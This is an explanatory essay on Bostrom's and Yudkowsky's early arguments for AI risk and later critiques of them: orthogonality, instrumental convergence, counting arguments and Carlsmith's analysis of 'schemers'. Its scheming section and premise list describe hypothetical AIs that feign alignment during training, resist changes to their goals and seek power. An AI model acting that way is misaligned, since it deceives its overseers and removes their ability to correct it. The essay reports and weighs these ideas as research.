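# Bostrom and Yudkowsky's early arguments for AI risk, and how the case has been reformulated since

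## Where the early arguments came from and what they claimed

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the early arguments for AI risk between about 2001 and 2014. Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who was then at Oxford. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher who worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably not share human values, and that it could destroy or displace humanity while pursuing something else. This early case was philosophical and rested on general claims about minds, goals and intelligence, with almost no experimental evidence. Most of it came before the machine-learning systems to which people now apply it. Critics have since attacked every part of it, and many who still accept the conclusion argue for it differently.

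### The authors and their texts

Both men started from an idea proposed in 1965 by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He suggested that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, and that each improvement would help them find more, until they far surpassed human intelligence. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Later writers, including Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, preferred the term "the singularity".

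Bostrom's first contribution, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was about when superintelligence might arrive. In a 2002 paper, he surveyed the ways humanity might go extinct. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) considered what a superintelligence would want. It defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect. Bostrom thought it crucial that designers give a real superintelligence motives friendly to people, because it might become too powerful to stop.

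Yudkowsky had written about the same problem two years earlier and at much greater length. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length work that the Singularity Institute released on 15 June 2001, he used "Friendly AI" to mean systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine staying stupid or believing something false, arguing that it would fail once the machine improved. His next major statement was the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky's August 2006 draft of the chapter opens with a warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it.

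Also in 2008, Stephen Omohundro published two papers on the "basic drives" of AI systems, meaning tendencies that any advanced system will have unless its designers act against them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom called those papers pioneering and turned the idea into one of two formal theses. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented the whole argument to a general audience. By 2015, according to the Wikipedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates were voicing concern.

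Bostrom and Yudkowsky read and cited each other throughout, and together they wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook. It is fair to treat their early work as a single case, though they differed in temperament and often in detail.

### Agents, utility functions and neural networks

The arguments in these texts are about capable agents in general, and none assumes a particular way of building AI. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it runs on one digital computer, a network of them, or cultured brain tissue. In 2012 he allowed for minds so alien that they contain nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that powerful AI depended on some new insight in software, but did not guess what it would be.

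An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions that tend to bring about certain outcomes. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, it can weigh the utility U of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the action a, and add up the results:

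EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is the expected utility of the action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest sum is an expected-utility maximiser. The formula does not limit which outcomes U can score highly, so U could measure human happiness or the number of bricks in Belgium.

Today's leading systems are built differently. They are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Training by reward, also called reinforcement learning, doesn't require a correct answer to copy. Instead, an automatic check or a human judge scores the network's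 outputs, and the procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely. A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. They then train it further, partly by reward, to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks with software tools.

No one writes a utility function into such a model, and people disagree about whether it ends up with anything resembling one. The early texts often describe a machine with a clearly specified goal. In 2003 Bostrom even recommended building a superintelligence around an explicit top goal, because he thought such a machine would reliably keep the goal it started with. Much of the later debate is about how much the early case depends on that picture and how much it only used it as an illustration.

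### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Before he argued that AI was dangerous, Yudkowsky wanted to bring about an intelligence explosion. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of autobiographical blog posts, he recalled coming across the idea in 1996 and knowing at once that he would spend his life making it happen. When somebody objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He reasoned that since he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, a far better thinker would surely have far better ethics.

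By 1997 Yudkowsky had a formal-looking argument, which he reconstructed with some pain in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It held that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so this possibility adds nothing to the expected utility of any action. One should therefore act as if life has a meaning. People have failed to discover that meaning, but a superintelligence might succeed, so building one is right. Anyone who feared that it would wipe out humanity had to be saying either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong either.

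The arithmetic in the cancelling step is passable. Yudkowsky later identified his mistake as an unstated assumption that a chain of logic able to compel any mind would be the same thing people mean by "right".

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how he took this for a small flaw in a sound theory and tried to fix it by specifying a fallback morality that programmers could write into the machine. The fix mattered more than the doubt because it made him think about morality for the first time as something an engineer would have to spell out.

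*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) belongs to this middle stage. Yudkowsky later recalled that he treated Friendliness as a precaution at the time and was not sure that a superintelligence with a pointless goal was possible. The text is consistent with his recollection. In it, an imagined sceptic describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) and converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky promises to show that such stories are mostly anthropomorphic, meaning they project human traits onto machines.

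A science fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished finally changed his mind. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) explains that the story's plot depended on a physical effect that guaranteed a certain outcome by constraining the events leading up to it. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence. All three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities, but the effect and natural selection do so without wanting anything. He called the general category an optimisation process. On this view, a superintelligence is machinery that links possible actions to predicted outcomes and steers by a utility function. A different function would steer the same machinery towards a different outcome, and no step in the process checks whether that outcome is worthwhile. He concluded that his own 1997 design would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools,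 such as computers with no programs to run. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he placed the realisation in late 2002 and described deciding to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build such a machine.

Yudkowsky wrote these recollections six or more years afterwards, and he says he cannot bear to reread his old writing and is unsure of the order of events. But the direction of the change is clear, and it helps explain whom the arguments address. The younger Yudkowsky resembled one of the intended readers, the person who expects a clever machine to be wise. Bostrom was addressing the same kind of reader in 2012 when he warned that nobody can "blithely assume" a superintelligence will care about science, benevolence or spiritual growth.

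The other intended reader expects the machine to behave like a person, for good or ill. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, in a passage Bostrom quoted at length, describes old magazine covers on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently never asked why an insect would find her attractive. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same complaint about stories of robot rebellion, in which machines resent their low status as an ape might. On their view, a machine without an ape's ancestry has no reason to resent anything or to be kind.

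### The paperclip example

The best-known illustration of these arguments is in the 2003 paper, where Bostrom gave it only a few lines. In the example, a well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the machine's top goal turns out to be making as many paperclips as possible. The machine resists every attempt to change this goal and converts first the Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It does not hate people, but they are in its way or made of something it can use.

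Bostrom chose paperclips because the goal is arbitrary, and he did not predict that anyone would build a paperclip-maximizing AI. The example separates two things that readers tend to confuse: how good a system is at getting results and whether the results are worth having.

### The six premises

The following steps take their wording from the 2010 paper and from Bostrom. No early text lays out the case in exactly these steps, but the 2010 paper, which is a few pages long, comes closest to a complete statement.

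1. *Possible minds vary widely.* Bostrom asked his readers to imagine a space that contains every possible mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in it, since their brains have the same layout and the same types of cell, and all of humanity forms one small cluster. An intelligent alien would at least have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of them.

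2. *Intelligence does not fix goals.* This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. More or less any degree of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, a final goal being something that an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and he added in a footnote that it does not make any chosen goal easy to install.

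3. *Human values are hard to convey.* What people ultimately care about is extremely complicated, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, and introspection does not reveal how complicated. A fixed list of commands that sounded good to its authors would leave things out. They thought a machine might have to learn human values by watching people and asking them questions. Bostrom considered it probably easier, technically, to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare.

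4. *A capable agent pursues its goal coherently.* The authors expected advanced systems to act as though they were maximising one consistent measure, and to protect that measure from change. Gandhi does not want to kill people, runs the illustration of Yudkowsky and colleagues, so he will refuse a pill that would make him want to. An AI able to rewrite its own code would likewise judge each revision by the goals it has now. Bostrom reasoned the same way in 2003, while conceding that human beings, with their competing drives, may have no top goal to protect.

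5. *Most goals make power useful.* Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it if it survives, keeps its goals intact and commands more resources. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence. Human life depends on energy and matter that a machine could put to other uses, which is why the 2010 paper locates the danger in indifference and not in malice. The same paper contains a warning about appearances: an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence while it is weak, because it cannot achieve anything once somebody has destroyed it.

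6. *The transition is fast and allows one attempt.* Bostrom thought that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". Yudkowsky and colleagues gave some reasons: better AI speeds up research on AI, and by the time the right software exists there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They acknowledged a pressure in the other direction, since the easy improvements come first. If the first superintelligence has no rival and defends its goals, its makers cannot go back and correct them.

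The wide variety of minds and the independence of goals from intelligence show only that a dangerous superintelligence could exist. The difficulty of conveying values makes it likely that a real project would produce one, and coherence and the usefulness of power make a wrong goal a threat to everybody. Speed removes the usual remedy of noticing the fault and repairing it. The authors were also more confident in some of these claims than in others. Bostrom stated orthogonality as a thesis, but qualified his sentence about days and years with both "may" and "perhaps".

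Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky concluded at the time that people should refrain from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that anyone could enforce a treaty restricting it, and their institute worked mainly on how to make an AI Friendly. Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence would probably arrive eventually anyway, and that it could protect humanity from other dangers, especially advanced nanotechnology. He recommended developing it with great care and as soon as possible.

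## The space of possible minds

The early case starts from the claim that possible minds vary widely, which Yudkowsky argued for by first explaining why human minds vary so little. If an organ needs ten parts, each supplied by a separate gene that half the population carries, only (1/2)^10 of the population, or 1 in 1,024, will have the complete organ. A gene for the tenth part is useful only where the other nine are already common, so in a species that reproduces sexually, complicated machinery either becomes universal or does not evolve. Yudkowsky's example in the 2008 chapter was that one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He thought the same was true of brains. People in every known culture feel joy, disgust, anger and fear, and their faces show these emotions in the same way.

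Because human minds are so alike, our ancestors could predict every powerful intelligence they met, all of them human, by imagining themselves in its place. People still do this with things that are not human, often without noticing, and even when they believe those things are unlike people. Yudkowsky described a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects insisted that God can be in many places and attend to many events at once. When the same subjects retold stories in which God saves people from drowning, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's role, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

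People can also repeat the mistake after someone has pointed it out. An illustrator who concedes that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects might still argue that the insect will surely come to appreciate soft skin and re-engineer itself to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

Yudkowsky describes the space of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a blog post on the website Read the Sequences. He places all humans in one tiny dot, surrounded by minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people, then whatever those minds might grow into, and then all other possible minds. Humans and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. Two AI designs need not have even that much in common, so "AIs" is too broad a category for general predictions about what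 its members will do.

Yudkowsky then argued in the post that if a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are up to 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds of that size. Any one of them could disprove a claim about all of them, or prove a claim that at least one has some property. He therefore advised against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

Bostrom made the parallel argument in 2012 by comparing Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill. He explained that their personalities seem far apart only because we set our scale by the differences among humans. He also observed that treating machines as people distorts judgements of ability as well as motive. People credited ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, with understanding. They also underestimate how hard seeing and moving are, because both come easily to them.

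### A warning and a prediction

The variety of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have human motives, whether kind or hostile. It is also a reason to doubt some pessimists' claim that every superintelligence will want to destroy us, since that claim generalizes about a whole class of minds.

The other conclusion is that, because most possible minds do not care about people, the one we build probably won't either. This is a counting argument, and a description of the space of possible minds does not support it on its own. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement on an explanatory website, allows for claims about most minds, but adds that a designer who dislikes a common property can look for a special case that lacks it. The designer's chance of finding one depends on how they search.

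Yudkowsky pointed out in his chapter that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that do, even though such designs are rare among all possible programs, because they pick designs they understand. Yudkowsky worried about builders who accumulate working algorithms without understanding why they work, and who trust that the result will be friendly. He compared the early enthusiasm for neural networks to alchemy. Modern developers partly resemble these builders, because they choose a training procedure and the procedure sets the weights. Predicting the goals of their systems therefore requires a claim about what the procedure selects.

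In symbols, let P(g) be the probability that a given process produces a system with goals g. The probability of an acceptable result is the sum over all acceptable goals:

P(acceptable) = Σ P(g), for every acceptable g

If there are N possible goal systems, K of them are acceptable, and all are equally likely, the probability of getting an acceptable one is K/N. Without the assumption that all are equally likely, the counts alone don't determine that probability.

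Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 2^100 goal systems is acceptable, or about 1 in 10^30. A random draw would almost certainly fail. Now suppose the selection process applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which eliminates half of the remaining candidates but never an acceptable one. Each test supplies one bit of selection. After 90 tests, the odds of drawing an acceptable system are 1 in 1,024, and after 100, only acceptable systems remain. A hundred bits is only a little information, less than a computer uses to store thirteen characters of plain text. However, if the tests select for high scores in training, they will produce acceptable goals only to the extent that high scores and acceptable goals are correlated.

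A large space of possibilities is not an obstacle in itself. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument to the creationist argument that working proteins could not have arisen by chance because hardly any of the possible amino acid sequences function. Functional sequences may be that rare, but natural selection does not draw proteins at random.

### Garfinkel's aeroplane

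Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated the objection with aeroplane windows in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he said, because only one of the many combinations of open and closed windows has them all closed. An airliner with a hundred windows would have 2^100 combinations, yet nobody expects to board one with open windows.

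Garfinkel's second example was about goals. Most of the preferences he could have about how matter is arranged in the room where he sat would require tearing every object apart and putting the pieces in exact places, but evolution gave him no such preference. These preferences are the majority because there are far more ways for things to be scattered than intact. He allowed that the share of possible designs with a property may help somewhat in predicting whether a real design will have it, but thought this could easily matter less than whether the development process favours benign results.

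He had three reasons to think that AI development does. If progress is gradual, developers will see minor failures before serious ones and correct course. Making a system capable and making it do what people want are also partly the same work, so a team that cannot get a robot to clean properly is unlikely to end up with a highly competent robot that does something else. Finally, a small change to a neural network's weights usually makes only a small change to its behaviour, and he thought that murdering people for their atoms was very different from doing roughly what was asked.

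Garfinkel conceded that a system can behave very differently when its surroundings change, as a self-driving car trained on good roads might on ice. In 2020 such failures mostly looked like incompetence. He mentioned a newer worry that a more sophisticated system might remain competent in new surroundings while pursuing an unintended goal, but said he did not properly understand the case for it.

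The aeroplane example works as an objection to arguments that rely only on counting possible minds. It is weaker as grounds for optimism, because anyone can see an open window and close it before take-off. Garfinkel's feedback loop depends on failures being visible in this way, but developers have to infer a system's goals largely from its behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout testing.

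### The argument about schemers

The most detailed dispute about counting concerns systems whose behaviour would hide their goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. This is a form of deceptive alignment. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode. A model that isn't scheming must want the coins, the reward, or something that closely tracks them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and would collect the coins anyway to get through training. More possible goals lead to scheming than to honest coin collecting, so, other things equal, developers should expect training to produce a schemer.

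Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because training may favour one class of model over another. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob ate dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may prefer Mexican food. If you don't know his taste, you may be inclined to split your guesses between the two cuisines more evenly than the number of restaurants would suggest.

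Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy counting argument. If scheming is a good strategy for a model, there seem to be many ways for the model to become a schemer and still earn high reward. Unless somebody can explain why training would avoid all of them, the possibility deserves real weight. This is a weaker conclusion than that schemers are likely because they are numerous. Carlsmith admits that the argument is "not especially principled" but is moved by it.

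Belrose and Pope (2024) rejected both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They began with a parody of the strict argument. A network overfits when it handles its training examples correctly but fails on new ones. To generalise, a network has to follow a fairly specific rule, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on new examples. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the strict argument's reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

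Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to each pair. Training on 992 problems still leaves about 10^430,096,561 assignments that fit every training example. The share of these that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. In practice, networks trained on this task do generalise.

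The space of possible networks also contains many that fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples. Many of the bad networks had weights close to that network's, so ordinary training passes near many bad solutions without settling on them.

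Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post that returned to the dispute two years later, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, meaning a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle.

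- Pick the two endpoints at random. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the opposite third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle. The point must lie in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle. It must fall within a smaller circle of half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

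Each method treats something different as equally likely, and the question does not determine which method to use. A counting argument about AI requires the same kind of choice. One can count goals, behaviours, programs or settings of the weights, and the proportions may differ depending on which is counted.

One way to defend the argument is to treat goals as more basic than behaviour and apply the rule only to goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks contain a separate slot for a goal, with general machinery to serve whatever is in it, because specialised machinery is easier to learn. Even an explicit internal target might not become the goal of the whole system. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They think searching through more plans would turn up ones that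 exploit quirks in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Commenters on the essay replied that the parody counts the wrong things. Many different settings of the weights produce the same input-output rule, and simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise, which they do. Carlsmith discusses work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that in some contexts ordinary training behaves roughly like repeatedly drawing random weights until a set performs well. A counting argument depends on a claim of this kind about how training selects weights, though Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes also matters.

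The reply answers the parody but does not show that schemers are common. Another participant objected that once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity, it is unclear what counting them adds. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 0.6. It remains to be shown whether simple goals tend to be the intended ones. The addition example offers little help with this, because an overfitted network can be caught by testing it on new problems, whereas a capable schemer would pass any test that it did not take for a real chance at power.

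A schemer needs extra computation to keep track of its plan, check whether the time to act has come and hide what it is doing. For this reason, Carlsmith expects a direct comparison of the finished models to favour non-schemers. He thinks scheming is most likely to arise if training happens to produce a suitable goal early and the model then protects it. Belrose and Pope refute the strict argument, but their estimate of 0.1 per cent needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers, and they offered only a brief sketch of that. The hazy argument is still a reason to investigate, but it does not supply a probability.

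### What training on human text changes

One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* defended counting by arguing that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny fraction of almost any space unless somebody builds a lot of very specific information into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet mice evolved legs without difficulty.

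Large language models contain a great deal of specific information about people because they are first trained to predict what people wrote. The early texts did not discuss this approach, though Bostrom came close. He listed inheritance as one way to predict a superintelligence's motives. A digital mind copied from a human brain might keep the original's motives, unless the copying or later enhancement corrupted them. A language model learns from the writing of many people, which ties it to human minds less closely than copying a brain would, but it means that developers no longer start from an arbitrary point in Yudkowsky's space of possible minds.

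The clearest effect is on the assumption that human concepts are too complicated for a machine to acquire easily. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion adjustable values devotes at most 1 per cent of its capacity to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 of them. Each then takes up, on average, no more than a millionth of the model. Since any capable model will need to represent what its developers want anyway, aiming it at that goal may take very little extra capacity. This weakens the argument that training will favour an alien goal because alien goals are simpler, but doesn't eliminate it, since the model also represents countless other things at which it could be aimed just as easily.

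Belrose and Pope go further and expect a model's goals to resemble those shown in its training data. They do not say which patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations when the data contain contradictory ones. Human writing contains many such contradictions, recording generosity and patience alongside ambition, deceit and the wish to stay alive. A model that closely resembled its sources would be less alien than a paperclip maximiser but might still be dangerous in ways familiar from human history.

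There are also reasons to expect models trained on human text to differ from people. Yudkowsky's argument from genetics explains why human minds share their machinery, but a neural network does not share that evolutionary history and can produce humanlike text by other means. Carlsmith suggests that a model may measure time in fragments of text or steps of computation, which have no fixed relation to the clock, and that its memory may work quite differently from ours. Even models trained on the same data may not resemble each other. Carlsmith cites McCoy and colleagues, who trained several copies of BERT, an early language model, on one dataset and found that they sometimes generalised in very different ways.

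The disagreement continues in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a reply to the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. It takes the book's central thesis to be that present training methods will produce fundamentally alien minds, and objects that the book supports this with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. The commenter who defended counting in 2026 put the chance that a superintelligence would be friendly at almost zero if its weights were random, about 20 per cent after training on human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. He said these were the first figures that came into his head. Even so, nearly all of the change in his estimates comes from training, and how training affects a system's goals is an empirical question.

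## The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that greater intelligence does not narrow the range of final goals an agent could have. In 2012 he wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent's position on one axis leaves its position on the other open. The thesis therefore rejects the idea that every mind clever enough to threaten humanity would come to want roughly the same good things, even if a stupid mind could want anything.

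The thesis depends on defining intelligence narrowly as skill in reaching goals, whatever they are. Bostrom illustrated this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because a man who was brilliant at arranging for all his agony to fall on Tuesdays would still be intelligent in this narrow sense.

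Bostrom also allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent may need some processing power before a goal can guide its decisions. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions are little comfort, since they rule out unwieldy or self-defeating goals but leave most harmful ones possible.

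### Three claims under one name

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims, and an argument for one may do nothing for the others.

- *Possibility.* Among all possible agents there are highly intelligent ones with more or less any final goal.
- *Parity.* A highly intelligent agent with a harmful or pointless goal is no harder to build than a benevolent one.
- *Forecast.* The methods that developers actually use will tend to produce highly intelligent systems with goals that people would not want.

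Bostrom's wording commits him only to the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. That could be true even if 999 of every 1,000 superintelligences were kind, so the early case needs more to support its conclusion about what would probably happen. The early authors added the claim that human values are hard to convey. Bostrom also went beyond treating all goals alike when he remarked that simple goals would be easier to build in than humanlike values. That may be true, but it does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

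*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes much of the confusion to the name. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so they read the thesis as a claim that an agent's intelligence gives no information about its goals. In a small poll for the post, 14 of 16 respondents chose an option in which intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 instead chose options about theoretical possibility.

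If i is a level of intelligence and g a goal, the claim of no correlation is:

P(g | i) = P(g)

If goals and intelligence were statistically independent, the probability of a goal would be the same at every level of intelligence. Bostrom did not argue for this, and it would not imply disaster. Under independence, developers who gave weak systems acceptable goals 99 times in 100 would do equally well with strong systems. A pessimistic conclusion also requires the premise that acceptable goals are rare, and the usual support for that premise is a counting argument.

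### Hume, and replies for those who reject him

Bostrom set out to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue the good, whatever goal it started with. According to this objection, such an agent will acquire certain beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs will necessarily motivate it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Someone who learns that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. On this view, a machine could know everything about human welfare and have no desire that would lead it to act on that knowledge.

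Many philosophers disagree with Hume, so Bostrom offered them three other ways to accept the thesis. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but a strong enough standing desire could override them. A highly intelligent agent also might not acquire those motivating beliefs. Finally, there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, but an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to fully grasp them.

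With these replies, the thesis no longer depends on Hume, but each reply describes a way the thesis could be true without establishing that it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to them for this reason. They also don't address how often intelligent systems would turn out one way or the other, so they don't support the forecast.

### Armstrong's constructions

A more direct defence is to explain how somebody could build the agents in question, as Stuart Armstrong did in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) while working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. Counterexamples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He defended the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal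 is of manageable complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For agents that people could really build, he claimed only that high intelligence probably constrains goals very little.

Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises any reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine asking a similar super-agent to design a smaller agent that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that the super-agent would fail for some goal. They must also say that a human society would fail at the same task after a million years of well-funded work, even if a powerful being had truthfully threatened to destroy everybody unless they succeeded. Armstrong considered these claims extraordinarily strong.

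He described several ways to build a human-level AI with a given goal G. A machine modelled on people could have any goal that a person has ever had, and his list of human types runs from religious saints to serial killers. People pursue an even wider range of goals as means to other ends. Someone with a gun to his head will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, without becoming any less intelligent. A designer could therefore write a simple subroutine to play the gunman, checking progress towards G and punishing the rest of the system whenever it falls short.

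His main argument about superintelligence uses an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of possible actions. A human-level AI with goal G, connected to the oracle, can ask what each available action would lead to and take the one that best serves G. Together the two systems form a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think oracles are impossible.

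The oracle argument relies on separating an adviser's skill from its aims, as people often do when they consult experts whose aims they do not share. An opponent could reply that a sufficiently clever oracle would see what its answers were for and refuse to give them. Armstrong found it hard to believe that only agents with certain goals could have a general skill at predicting consequences. He admitted that a related proposal, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence to serve the goal G, would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee.

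These constructions make possibility very plausible. They also give parity some support, because the parts that carry the goal are simple compared with the parts that carry the intelligence. They provide little evidence about what real projects will produce, as Armstrong acknowledged. He expected actual teams to use particular methods aimed at a narrow target, and he thought the thesis was relevant in practice only as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that all of his constructions could work in principle even if most superintelligences had similar motives, as most people do.

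### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky gives a separate defence of parity in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum that he edited with others. He imagines aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty in responding. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for a better plan, and they would still remember to eat and do useful research. These questions are purely factual, so a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well, without needing some strange defect to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

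In what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the thesis, an agent with a given goal need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires. He does not claim that every design can take every goal. For example, an agent built like AIXI can care only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to a goal like filling the world with diamonds. He also accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if agents had special difficulty keeping any goal other than kindness when they examined or rewrote themselves.

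The argument is persuasive about finished agents, but it doesn't explain how they acquired their abilities. People who make paperclips for pay learned to plan and experiment with the help of curiosity, play and company, all of which they valued for their own sake. Yudkowsky replies that a finished paperclip maximiser needs no curiosity, because it can work out that research will lead to more paperclips. That doesn't settle whether a learning system could become that capable while valuing only paperclips. If parity means that agents with different goals are equally hard to build, it depends on the answer.

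### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If that is right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it would discover mathematical truths, and stop making paperclips as a result. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, divides this hope into three claims: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and learning it compels the agent to obey. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each claim. Someone who gave each a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, would give the combination a chance of one in eight.

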